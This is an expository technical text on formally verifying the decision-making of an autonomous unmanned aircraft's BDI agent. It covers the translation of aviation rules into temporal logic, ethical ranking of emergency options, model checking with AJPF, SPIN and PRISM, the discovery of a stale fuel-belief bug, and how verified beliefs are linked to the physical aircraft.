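So far, the group has translated rules it chose because they were fairly clear. Webster and colleagues describe the Rules of the Air as a whole as imprecise and ambiguous. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* points out that replacing "pilot" with "autonomous system" throughout would leave them just as open to interpretation. An examiner assessing human candidates settles the meaning case by case, but it has to be settled before a rule can be written as a formula.

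A German traffic rule on overtaking says that a driver changing lanes must not endanger anyone behind. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* describes how researchers had to give "endangered" a precise meaning before they could formalise the rule, a step they called concretisation. The aviation studies likewise give "danger of collision" a precise meaning. In the 2014 study, Webster and colleagues took 500 feet as the safe distance between aircraft, a figure they borrowed from a rule about low flying. The choice is sensible, but the regulator did not make it. Some requirements are hard to make precise even in this way, such as those that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill level could do.

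Rules can also conflict. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, but it must turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on. For the simple controller in their 2011 study, Webster and colleagues restricted the left-turn formula to times when nothing is approaching, which gives the collision rule priority. Few pilots would disagree with that priority, but the person writing the formula chose it. The published formula for the BDI version omits the restriction. Together with the head-on formula, it would require an agent near an aerodrome both to turn right and not to turn right if the agent believed that it should change heading and that an object was approaching. Both formulas passed the check, so the agent presumably never held all of these beliefs at once without an instruction overriding the left-turn rule.

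Many rules also have an unwritten exception. Webster and colleagues suggest that "in situation A do B" really means "do B unless you believe that it is likely to cause a serious problem". They give the example of an oncoming aircraft that drops its left wing, which suggests it is about to turn left. Turning right, as the rule requires, would then make a collision more likely. They gave their agent plans for turning left in this case and replaced the original property with three, covering an intruder that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three.

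The new behaviour is better airmanship, and the group argues that it does not really conflict with the rules, because pilots interpret the rules the same way. However, the same people changed the program and then the requirement. A successful check after that confirms that the agent does what its programmers think a good pilot would do. For certification, someone independent would have to agree with that judgement.

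It may still be possible to formalise much more of the rule book. Webster and colleagues report that Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, wrote sixty of the Rules of the Air in linear temporal logic in 2012 but did not verify an aircraft against them. In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, Dubot analysed aviation reference documents to derive a first set of logical rules for how an autonomous civil aircraft should behave. However, the number of formulas is a poor measure of progress because one formula can stand for three rules. In their 2014 study, Webster and colleagues say that correct translation cannot be taken for granted, and recommend using established requirements engineering methods to collect and manage the requirements.

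### When every option breaks a rule

In some emergencies, an aircraft cannot comply with every rule, so it cannot satisfy a property that forbids every violation. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the agent should choose the least bad option according to a ranking, and that a model checker should verify that it does. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes a working prototype written in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen.

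The agent normally uses its ordinary plans, which the researchers assume engineers have already verified against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried one without success, it asks an external planner for alternatives. The planner labels each alternative with the concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people". Each concern has a rank for the current flight phase, and a higher number means a more serious violation. The agent compares two plans as follows:

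1. It finds the most serious concern that each plan would violate, and prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank.
2. If the ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank.
3. If those numbers are also equal, it makes the same comparison at the next rank down.

Dennis and colleagues developed three scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the first, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead and a staff member is to the right. In the second, an intruder keeps approaching after the aircraft has turned right as the rules require. In the third, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land.

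| Emergency | Option | Concerns at risk (rank) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | Chosen |
| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | |
| | Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) | Chosen first |
| | Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) | Chosen when the left turn fails |
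| | Emergency landing | 500-feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) | |
| Low fuel | Field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), 500-feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), critical infrastructure (4) | |
| | Field with people | 500-feet rule (2), people (5) | |
| | Empty public road | 500-feet rule (2), critical infrastructure (4) | Chosen |

In the low-fuel case, the agent rules out the field with people because its worst violation has rank 5. The road and the field with power lines each have one violation of rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. It chooses the road because only the field with power lines has a violation of that rank.

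This method is simple enough for a person to follow and check by hand. However, Dennis and colleagues rank plans by which concerns they violate, without accounting for how severe or how likely each violation is. A remote chance of injuring someone therefore outweighs the certain loss of the aircraft, and no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh one of a higher rank. A pilot would consider both the likelihood and the extent of the damage. The agent also depends on the planners to propose the options and label them correctly, and in the prototype the researchers wrote the planners' answers by hand for each scenario.

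### Verifying the least-bad choice

To verify the choice, the researchers made the agent store extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and which concerns its current plan violated. For the erratic intruder, they checked four properties, one for each concern. If φ is a concern and L is the list of concerns that count as at least as serious, each has the form:

`□(B concern(φ) ⇒ B others_violate(L))`

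Whenever the agent's chosen plan violates φ, every plan it has not yet tried violates something in L. The checker let each plan succeed or fail and let the intruder appear or disappear at any point. It explored 54 states in 21 to 25 seconds for each property.

These four properties are weaker than the rule for choosing plans. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base. The landing violates three concerns and the return to base violates only one of those three, so the agent has made the worse choice. But all four formulas still hold, because the return to base risks a collision with an aircraft, which is on the list for every concern that the landing violates. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. They also call the work preliminary, partly because the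 extra beliefs could affect how the program runs.

The later work varied the conditions more widely. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes a check that used unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns and confirmed that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. This result is the most general because it tests the method of choosing without depending on a particular emergency. Another check varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only when there was no field. Dennis and colleagues claim in the 2016 paper that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", a qualification that covers mistakes by the sensors and the planner.

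### Who sets the ranking

The proof takes the ranking as given, and the ranking comes from outside the agent. Dennis and colleagues describe the agent as autonomous in its choice of actions but not in its choice of ethical policy. An agent that follows a bad policy will still pass verification, because verification only establishes that the agent follows the policy it was given.

The paper's printed program for the brake failure ranks the outcomes in the opposite order to the text, with damage to the aircraft itself as the most serious and a collision with a manned aircraft as the least. This is presumably a slip in the listing, because the agent turned left as intended. With the printed ranks, it would have continued straight into the other aircraft, and a proof that it had chosen the least bad plan would still have succeeded.

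The paper's general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but its brake-failure scenario treats damage to runway lights as worse than damage to the aircraft. This difference does not affect the choices in the table, but it would affect a choice between hitting the lights and wrecking the aircraft. The researchers let rankings vary with the flight phase and assume that the aircraft is in one known phase at a time. If two situations with separate rankings overlapped, the agent might be unable to compare a concern from one with a concern from the other.

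One option is to have the people affected approve the ranking. For an aircraft, they might include the operator, the regulator, other pilots and residents under the flight path. Dennis lists identifying these stakeholders as an open question, and Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting their values would not by itself guarantee a correct system.

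An example in Dennis's slides shows why. A smart home gives a large positive value to people's safety and small negative values to switching on the lights and making people leave the house. A resident might accept all of these values, and the fault appears only when they are combined with the home's decision rule, which forbids it to intend any negative consequence. In a fire, the home can make people safe only by getting them to leave, which has a negative value, so it does not evacuate them.

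Dennis therefore proposes two kinds of check in addition to the proof that the system chooses the least bad option. Sanity checks test for overriding safety concerns and legal limits, and scenario probing tests whether the system makes the right choice in specific cases. Engineers could require that an unmanned aircraft never continues towards a manned aircraft while the planner offers a route that endangers only runway lights. This requirement does not refer to the ranking, so the check would fail if somebody had entered the ranks in the wrong order.

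## Checking the agent program with a model checker

Once a requirement is written as a formula, engineers could run the agent many times and look for a run that violates it. The more runs are possible, the less confidence this gives, and a BDI program can have an enormous number of possible runs, mainly because it tries another plan when one fails.

### How many ways a BDI program can run

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, describe an agent whose goal is to get home. It has separate plans for taking the train, cycling and catching the bus. If the agent walks to the station and finds that the trains are late, the train plan fails and it chooses another. It might then find that the buses are on strike, and cycle home because the rain has stopped. Each such sequence of successes and failures is a separate path through the program.

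Winikoff and Cranefield represent a BDI program as a goal-plan tree. A goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, only one of which has to succeed. A plan branches into actions and sub-goals, all of which have to succeed. To count the paths, they assume a regular tree in which every goal has j applicable plans and every plan above the lowest level has k sub-goals, with ℓ actions before, between and after the sub-goals. The depth d is the number of layers of goals.

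Let G⁺ and G⁻ stand for the numbers of successful and failed paths through a goal, and P⁺ and P⁻ for the same numbers for a plan. A plan at the lowest level is just a row of ℓ actions, so it can succeed in one way and fail in ℓ ways. Higher up, the counts are:

`G⁺(d) = Σ j!/(j−i)! × P⁻(d−1)^(i−1) × P⁺(d−1)`, summed for i from 1 to j

`G⁻(d) = j! × P⁻(d−1)^j`

`P⁺(d) = G⁺(d)^k`

`P⁻(d) = ℓ + (G⁻(d) + ℓ × G⁺(d)) × (1 + G⁺(d) + … + G⁺(d)^(k−1))`

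In the first formula, i is the number of plans the agent tries. All but the last fail, and the fraction is the number of orders in which the agent could choose them. A goal fails only if all j plans fail, again in any order. A plan succeeds if all its sub-goals do, and it stops at the first action or sub-goal that fails.

The table works through a small tree with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and ℓ = 1.

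| Part of the tree | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with a single action | 1 | 1 |
| Goal with two such plans | 2×1 + 2×1×1 = 4 | 2×1² = 2 |
| Plan with two such goals | 4² = 16 | 1 + (2 + 4)×(1 + 4) = 31 |
| Goal with two such plans | 2×16 + 2×31×16 = 1,024 | 2×31² = 1,922 |

The whole tree has only 14 actions but 2,946 paths. If the agent gave up after the first failure instead of trying another plan, the tree would have 34 paths. Adding one more layer of goals brings it to 62 actions and about 24 trillion paths. At a million paths per second, a tester would need about nine months to test them all.

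Retrying also makes the agent more reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate how often the top goal fails in a tree with four layers of goals, three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, the top goal fails 98% of the time without retrying and 0.86% of the time with it. An aircraft designer would want the agent that retries, even though it is far harder to test.

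Many of the counted paths contain an implausible number of failures. If testers ignored every path with more than two failures, the small tree would have 426 paths left. Winikoff and Cranefield also admit that real programs do not form regular trees. But they keep the count down by ignoring the values of variables and considering one goal at a time. The Executive fits the tree poorly because it has only two goals and most of its published plans respond to polls and messages. Its number of paths therefore depends mainly on what its subsystems report and when.

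Winikoff and Cranefield argue for considering every path, even though nobody tests ordinary software that thoroughly, because an agent's history affects what it does next. A plan that works at the start of a mission may not work after another plan has failed halfway. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeats the analysis with a weaker criterion, which requires the tests to follow every branch of the program at least once, in any combination. The tree with 62 actions then needs 141 tests instead of 24 trillion, and a tree with 627 actions and about 10¹⁸⁵ paths needs 10,777.

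Running this many tests is feasible, but testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum. A set of 141 tests could exercise every plan without ever trying the intruder plan after a failed diversion. Winikoff also compared BDI programs with ordinary programs of the same size in which 1% of the statements handle exceptions, the highest proportion he cites from surveys of real code. The BDI program needed more tests at three of the four sizes he calculated and fewer at the fourth.

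In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield judged that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real-world use, and they did not regard model checking as the solution. The Liverpool experiments give some idea of what model checking could already do with a small agent and how long it took.

### How AJPF works

AJPF checks the agent program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent. It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs from NASA's Ames Research Center. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* describes how an interpreter written in Java runs the Gwendolen program, while Java PathFinder provides the virtual machine that executes the interpreter's instructions. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine, which follows a single course through a program, Java PathFinder's can store the program's state at any point, return to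 it later and take a different course.

A check proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers read the agent's program and list every perception and message that could affect it.
2. They write a Java stand-in for the environment, in which each uncertain input is a choice between possible values. In an ordinary run, the program picks a value at random. Under the model checker, it tries each one.
3. AJPF converts the opposite of the property into an automaton, a small state machine that recognises runs that break the requirement.
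4. AJPF runs the agent. At each state, it consults the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action to see which parts of the formula are true, and moves the automaton accordingly.
5. When the program reaches a choice, AJPF stores the state and follows the first value. When that path ends, or leads to a state that AJPF has already explored, it goes back and follows the next value.
6. If the automaton accepts a path, AJPF stops and reports an error, with the states that led to it. If there are no choices left to explore, it reports that it detected no errors.

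Model checkers usually search for a run that satisfies the opposite of a requirement, because one such run is enough to refute the requirement. For example, one requirement might be that the Executive must eventually delete any belief about its fuel level. The opposite is that at some point it has such a belief and keeps it forever. The automaton for this opposite needs two states. It starts in the first and can move to the second when the Executive has a fuel belief, but it can stay in the second only while that belief remains. A run that lets it stay there forever violates the requirement. An automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs in this way is called a Büchi automaton.

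AJPF can stop once the program and the automaton return to exactly the same combination of states with the belief present throughout, since the agent could repeat that loop indefinitely. An ordinary test cannot establish this, because even if the belief is still in the database when a run ends, the agent might have deleted it a moment later.

AJPF tries every combination of the inputs that the engineers listed, so the engineers do not need to predict how the world will behave. However, some of these combinations may never occur in reality. For instance, air traffic control might never reply to a request for clearance on one path, and a property such as "the aircraft eventually takes off" would fail there even if the agent's program were correct.

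*Practical Verification* states an assumption about the environment as a separate formula, such as "controllers always reply eventually", and uses it to derive the wider property. Readers can then see what the result depends on, whereas an assumption inside the code of an environment model may be hard to find. If engineers learn more about the environment, they can revise the assumption and the derivation without checking the agent again. They can also check several agents separately and combine the results by logical deduction.

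A successful check applies to the program as this interpreter runs it. If a manufacturer rewrote the Executive in another language for the aircraft's computer, it would have to show separately that the new version behaved the same way.

### Keeping the number of states down

Webster and colleagues identify state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of branches, as the main limit on model checking. AJPF does not have to follow every sequence of inputs to the end, because different sequences can leave the program in the same state. For example, an intruder alert that comes on and goes off again may leave the Executive in the same state as before. AJPF detects the repeated state and goes back to the last unexplored choice. A model checker can therefore cover far more paths than it could run one by one, so the number of paths in a goal-plan tree is a poor predictor of how long checking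 will take.

The model checker treats two states as the same only if everything in them matches, including every belief. An agent that keeps old messages and readings rarely returns to an earlier state, so deleting beliefs it no longer needs makes it easier to check and less likely to act on old information.

The Executive's polling and locks also help by limiting the orders in which messages can arrive and deeds can run. In one successful check, AJPF recorded 364 choices about data and only two about which concurrent part of the program to run next.

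The largest reduction in the state space comes from describing the environment through alerts instead of the positions and speeds of other aircraft. This works as long as the property being checked refers to an alert, but a rule about a distance in feet needs a model that includes distances.

Webster and colleagues simplified only the environment. They contrast this with the approach of Clarke, Grumberg and Long, who also simplified the program and could then check one with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states. AJPF therefore checked the actual program, but it had to execute all of its Java code. In the same successful check, it executed about 1.7 billion instructions to explore 365 new states, more than four million per state.

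### The fuel-belief error

In September 2012, Webster and colleagues ran AJPF on a version of the Executive that they had already tested in the flight simulator. Most of their properties held. One that failed was the requirement to delete fuel beliefs:

`□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))`

L is the fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. An old reading is dangerous because the Executive's plans look up the fuel level with a pattern such as `B fuel(level, F, N)`, and F can take its value from any reading that matches the pattern. Suppose the agent has an old reading of 200 litres and a new one of 60, and the planner offers a route that needs 100. If F takes the old value, the Executive could accept a route it does not have the fuel to complete.

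AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. It had explored 28 new states and revisited one of them without backtracking to try a different input, so it found the fault on the first path it followed.

The error report identified the violated property but not the cause. The group repeated the check in a mode that prints the agent's full state at each stage, which is slower and therefore normally off. At the point of failure, the relevant beliefs were:

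- `fuel(level,200,2)`, a reading of 200 litres from the second fuel message;
- `flightPhase(waitingAtRamp)`;
- `location(sumburgh)` and `destination(sumburgh)`.

The aircraft was at the ramp and had reached its destination, Sumburgh Airport, so the mission was over. The Executive makes its last fuel check after landing, so the group first suspected the six plans for landing and taxiing in. The first plan requests the fuel level and the third deletes the answer, so the fault was not in these plans.

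The group then went through the rest of the program. The Executive receives a fuel level before it taxis out, before the approach and before it taxis in, but the program contained no deletion for the first of these readings. AJPF had found the leftover belief at the other end of the mission.

Oddly, the missing deletion was for the first reading, but the leftover belief came from the second message. This is probably because each deletion removes one reading that matches its pattern, so once the database held two, a later plan could remove the older one and leave the newer. The printout accurately recorded what the agent believed at the time, but the engineers still had to read the program to work out why.

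To correct the fault, they added the deed `-fuel(level,F,N)` to a plan that runs once the taxi route is in effect, then checked the same property again. AJPF explored 365 new states in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds and reported no errors. This took about 21 times as long as the failed check, because AJPF can stop at the first violation but has to explore every branch before reporting success. The second check finished less than a day after the first.

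Simulated flights had almost certainly run the faulty plan many times, because every mission begins by planning a taxi route. The fault stayed hidden because VEC123 always had enough fuel that the old and new readings led to the same decision. Webster and colleagues suggest that a simulation might have exposed it if the aircraft had been near Sumburgh with too little fuel to approach and land, and the Executive had used the wrong reading.

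The decisive step in finding the fault was writing a requirement about the agent's beliefs as well as the aircraft's behaviour. The tests already reached the faulty plan, so better branch coverage would not have helped. Inspecting the belief database at the end of each simulated flight could have raised the same suspicion. The exhaustive search mattered more in the second check, where it showed that the corrected program deleted its fuel beliefs on every path.

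The correction could also have affected other properties. The changed plan asks the planner for a cruise route and then deletes the fuel belief. One of the other 22 properties requires the Executive to have a belief about its fuel when it later puts that route into effect. Another plan may supply that belief, but none of the published plans does. Webster and colleagues list all the properties as successfully checked, but they describe rechecking only the fuel-deletion property after the correction. For certification, engineers would need to repeat every check after each change. If all 23 checks took as long as the fuel-deletion check, repeating them would take about 46 hours of computing on the group's equipment.

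### Faster checks on separate models

SPIN is much faster than AJPF because it works on a simplified model that engineers write by hand. It needed only milliseconds per rule for the Liverpool group's first simple controller. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, describes a SPIN model with four processes that exchanged messages: the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and navigation manager sent alerts arbitrarily, so SPIN could explore every combination. The Gwendolen version that AJPF checked had 36 plans.

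SPIN's speed makes it useful early in a project, when engineers are still deciding how the controller should behave. But the proof applies only to the model. Webster and colleagues warn that if the aircraft's software already exists in another language, a handwritten model of it may be inaccurate and the result may be useless for certification. They suggest using a formal method to develop the software from the model, so that each step preserves the proved properties.

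Engineers also have to rewrite the properties for each tool, which can introduce errors. In the same technical report, the SPIN version of the taxi rule correctly requires a taxiing aircraft to have clearance. The printed AJPF version has an extra "not", so it requires an agent that believes it is taxiing not to believe it has clearance. This is probably a misprint, but a regulator would need to see the exact formula the tool checked.

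PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, can calculate the probability that a property holds. Webster and colleagues used it to study a sensor that recognises an aircraft approaching head-on 95% of the time. They found a probability of 0.867 that, whenever an object was approaching, the controller would be in its emergency-avoid state.

The answer is lower than 95%, presumably because a run counts as a success only if the controller responds to every approach in it. With three approaches, the probability would be 0.95³, or about 0.857. The result therefore depends on how many encounters the model produces in a run. Aviation safety limits are probabilities per flight hour, so an engineer would also need to know how often such encounters happen in real airspace. The group modelled only missed aircraft and left out false alarms, which it considered less of a problem for this rule.

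### Generating the model from the program

Engineers can avoid the risks of a handwritten model by generating one automatically. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) describes earlier work that modified AJPF to output models for SPIN or PRISM. AJPF still has to execute the program along all its possible paths to build the model, which Izzo and colleagues say takes a great deal of computation. Engineers can then check the model with the faster tool, and can use PRISM to calculate probabilities. The results apply to the real program, provided that the export works correctly.

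*Practical Verification* mentions two similar projects for Brahms, another agent language. Both rewrote the agents in Java. One then translated them directly for SPIN, and the other used Java PathFinder to generate the model.

Izzo and colleagues went further and changed the agent language to suit the model checker. Their Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) is a simplified version of the BDI language Jason, and software translates its programs directly into PRISM models. In each reasoning cycle, a LISA agent responds to all its current events and carries out the next action of every active plan, so the model does not need to record which events and plans are still waiting.

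If every plan has a different triggering condition, each event can trigger at most one plan. The agent never has to choose between plans, so PRISM can calculate a single probability for each outcome. If several plans share a condition, PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that the agent's choices could produce. In both cases, engineers must supply the probabilities of the sensor readings and of the results of the agent's actions.

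Izzo and colleagues also propose that the agent run these checks while operating, to predict the consequences of its options before it chooses. These checks must be much faster than those done for approval before flight, and the researchers say that most earlier methods were too slow for real-time use.

LISA also drops the distinction between beliefs and goals, since both can trigger plans. This makes the model smaller but removes information that might be needed to explain the agent's decisions. A record of a LISA agent's state might not show whether an entry was a belief or a goal, unless the programmer made this clear in its name. One argument for BDI programs is that they store the two separately.

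### Proof by deduction

Theorem provers help people construct mathematical proofs without exploring states one by one, so the proofs can cover infinitely many positions and speeds. *Practical Verification* discusses KeYmaera, a prover for systems that combine continuous movement with changes of mode. KeYmaera can prove stronger and more general results than a model checker, but the proofs usually take a long time and need highly skilled people. Complicated decisions are also awkward to express in its programming language.

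Platzer and Clarke used a prover to show that a particular manoeuvre always keeps two aircraft from colliding if both carry it out. An applicant could use this result about how the aircraft move alongside AJPF, which could check whether an agent begins the manoeuvre when it should.

The table compares what engineers could claim after using each approach.

| Approach | What they could claim | What it takes |
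|---|---|---|
| AJPF on the agent program | The program satisfies the property for every sequence of inputs in the environment model | Minutes to hours for each property |
| SPIN on a handwritten model | The model satisfies the property | Milliseconds per rule in the Liverpool example, plus evidence that the model matches the software |
| PRISM on a handwritten model | The property holds with a certain probability in the model | Similar computing time, the same evidence, and realistic probabilities |
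| Model exported from AJPF | The program has the property or probability that the second tool reports | A full exploration by AJPF and a reliable export |
| LISA program translated for PRISM | The program's outcomes have the calculated probabilities | A simpler agent language and realistic probabilities |
| Theorem prover | The mathematical description satisfies the property for every value it covers | Expert work over a long period |

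The fuel-belief error shows why the choice of approach matters. One of the Executive's plans was missing a single deed. An engineer writing a SPIN model from the design documents would probably have assumed that the agent replaced each old fuel reading with the new one, and SPIN would then have confirmed within moments that the model was correct. AJPF took longer, but it ran the plan that contained the mistake.

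## Connecting the agent's beliefs to the physical aircraft

The corrected Executive deletes its old fuel readings, but its program doesn't ensure that the new ones are accurate. If a fuel gauge stuck at 200 litres, the Executive would believe only the latest reading, which would be wrong once the aircraft had burned more fuel.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* expresses this limit in two formulas. A conventional safety proof tries to show `□¬bad`, that nothing bad ever happens. The proof about the agent shows `□B¬bad`, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. To conclude that the aircraft is safe, engineers also have to show that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that the aircraft carries out its commands. Fisher and colleagues treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a separate analysis, which they do not attempt in the article.

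Recent work still states properties about the agent's beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of checking that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without reaching the goal.

AJPF's property language has an operator, `P`, for facts about the environment. During a check, however, the environment is Java code that engineers wrote to simulate it, so a formula containing `P` tests the agent's beliefs against that code rather than against the real environment.

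### What the 2014 study assumes

Webster and colleagues justify most of their 23 formulas by stating what the rest of the aircraft must do. The table lists the main assumptions.

| Component | Assumption | Possible result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Detect-and-avoid sensor | It detects every intruder and alerts the Executive | The aircraft continues its cruise towards the intruder |
| Air traffic control link | It passes on any new instruction when the Executive polls it | The Executive keeps polling but never receives the instruction |
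| Fuel sensor | It reports the current level | The Executive accepts a route that needs more fuel than it has |
| Environment subsystem | Its notices are true | The aircraft diverts around airspace that is open |
| Route planner | It keeps reassessing the route and returns only valid routes that avoid other aircraft | The Executive puts a dangerous route into effect |
| Flight control system | It follows routes correctly and leaves the ramp only when told to | The aircraft moves while the Executive believes it is parked |

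In all six cases, the Executive could still satisfy the verified formulas. Stating the assumptions beside each formula at least lets a regulator see what else needs evidence. The group gave no such evidence for the sensors, which it assumed were always accurate because they had access to the simulator's true data.

### The 500-feet experiment

One of the group's two formulas for the 500-feet rule requires the Executive to eventually enter its emergency-avoid phase if the sensor warns of a possible approach within 500 feet. In this formula, the distance appears only in the name of the alert. The other formula, `□¬B separationUnsafe`, requires that the agent never believe `separationUnsafe`, a belief it acquires only if the distance to the intruder falls below 500 feet. To check this second formula, the group needed an environment model that contained distances.

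The researchers started from a recorded simulator flight of the head-on encounter described earlier. They noted VEC123's heading before the manoeuvre and after each of its two turns, and the time between the ends of those turns. They used these values to write a simple Java model of both aircraft, with latitude, longitude, heading and speed. Both flew at a constant altitude. The researchers also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed to detect and avoid an intruder.

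The model calculated the distance itself and set the agent's belief to match, so the belief was guaranteed to be accurate within the model. A real aircraft would have to estimate the distance with sensors that make errors.

With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the program had only one possible run. Webster and colleagues accept that checking a single run may look like testing, but argue that it offers more because the checker evaluates a formal property at every step and can report the states leading to a failure. This advantage is small, since an ordinary test could also measure the distance at every step. They then let the checker vary the range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the rule held for all 1,001 values.

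The group compared the closest approach in the model with that in the flight simulator. An earlier report of the experiment by Webster and colleagues also gives the figure for the shortest sensor range.

| Source | Sensor range (feet) | Minimum separation (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20,000 | 1,129 |
| Original model | 16,700 | 944 |
| Flight simulator | 20,000 | 820 |
| Model with a turn rate | 20,000 | 929 |

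The original model overstated the separation by 309 feet because it had the aircraft change heading by 10.6° instantly. In the simulator, the aircraft turned at 0.83° per second, so the change took about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced the modelled separation to 929 feet. The group repeated the check for every sensor range, and the rule still held.

The refined model still overestimates how far the aircraft passes from the intruder by 109 feet. Webster and colleagues suggest that one cause may be the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they left out of the model because of project constraints. For safety evidence, a model should preferably underestimate this distance. Engineers could compensate by requiring a separation of more than 609 feet in the model, but the 109-foot difference comes from one encounter at one sensor range.

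The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. In the original model, separation shrank by about 56 feet for every 1,000-foot reduction in sensor range. If it shrank at the same rate in the simulation, the aircraft would pass the intruder at about 635 feet with a sensor range of 16,700 feet and at 500 feet with a range of 14,300 feet. The group's result for the ranges it checked would therefore probably still hold. However, the original model would have put the shortest acceptable range at about 8,800 feet, and an engineer who relied on it might have chosen a sensor with far too short a range.

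The agreement between model and simulator is also not fully independent, because the group took the headings and turn rate from the same flight it used for comparison. The agreement shows that a simple model can reproduce one manoeuvre fairly well, but the simulator is itself a model, and the group did not compare either with a real aircraft.

### Physical detail against coverage

A more realistic environment model does not always make verification more reliable. Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports only whether an intruder is approaching head-on. A model checker that tries both possible readings covers everything the agent might do in response. If the environment model instead simulates positions and speeds, the sensor produces an alert only when the modelled aircraft approach each other head-on. If that never happens, the checker never runs the agent's plans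 for responding to an intruder.

*Practical Verification* calls the simpler kind of model an over-approximation, because it contains everything the sensors could report and more. If a property holds for every behaviour in such a model, it also holds for the real behaviours among them, though a reported failure may be a false alarm. The 500-feet model contains much less than the real world does, so its result covers only one head-on intruder on a fixed course, not an intruder from the side or a second aircraft behind the first.

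Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail. They also suggest varying the sensor range and the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, although this makes the checks take longer. Just 20 values each for starting point, speed and heading would turn the 1,001 cases into about eight million. Simple alerts are therefore better for most of the Executive's properties, with physical models reserved for rules that contain a number.

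### Proving the parts separately

Fisher and colleagues propose formal verification for an autonomous system's agent decisions, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for its control system, and tests in real environments for its hardware. Compositional verification, or assume-guarantee reasoning, combines the results. Engineers justify each assumption behind the agent's proof with a method that suits the component it describes, and then deduce a property of the whole system.

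The researchers verified that a search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found a person or that the area is empty. If its sensors detect everyone present and its motors work correctly, the robot will either find the person or leave an area that really is empty. If the sensors cannot detect a survivor under the rubble, that conclusion no longer holds, but the result about the robot's beliefs still does.

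A satellite that has to keep to a path in orbit is a more complicated case. Nobody can prove that it will never leave the path, because gas venting from a broken fuel line could push it off. Fisher and colleagues therefore divide the requirement. Engineers have to show that the sensors will detect the departure, while the model checker shows that the agent will then intend to return. They also verified the following property:

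`□(A goToPath ⇒ ◇B onPath) ∧ □(A maintainPath ⇒ (B onPath ⇒ □B onPath)) ⇒ ◇□B onPath`

The two conditions before the final arrow are assumptions. One is that whenever the agent acts to reach the path, it eventually believes it is there. The other is that once it acts to maintain its position on the path, it continues to believe it is there. Under these assumptions, the satellite's agent reaches a point after which it always believes it is on the path.

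Control engineers might separately prove `A goToPath ⇒ ◇onPath`, meaning that the manoeuvre eventually brings the satellite to its path. But the agent's assumption is that it will eventually believe the satellite is on its path, so somebody still has to show that the position sensors will report the satellite's arrival. This step would be easy to overlook because the two formulas look almost identical.

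Engineers can also weaken an assumption and check which properties they can still verify. When the researchers allowed for thruster faults that the satellite could not repair, they still verified that the agent eventually either always believes it is on the path or has told ground control about the problem.

For VEC123 and the 500-feet rule, a complete argument about a head-on encounter would need at least four results:

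| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor reports an oncoming aircraft by a stated distance | Sensor tests in varied weather and light |
| The Executive responds to the report within a stated time | Model checking, with measurements of the program's speed |
| The planner's route passes far enough from the intruder | Mathematical proof about the planning algorithm |
| The flight control system follows the route within a stated error | Control analysis, simulation and flight tests |

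The Liverpool studies come closest to supplying the second result, but their formula has no time limit. If two aircraft approach each other at 161 knots each, a ten-second delay brings them about 5,400 feet closer. On the rough estimate above, that would reduce the simulated separation from 820 feet to little more than 500. The first claim is difficult because tests can show that a sensor usually detects an aircraft, but a logical deduction requires that it always does. Engineers would have to replace "always" with a probability and account for it in the rest of the argument.

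### Detecting a broken assumption in flight

Evidence gathered before a flight cannot guarantee that every assumption will hold during the flight. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) observes that traditional methods often separate assurance during development from assurance during operation. The resulting assurance argument is fragmented and cannot adapt when the system changes.

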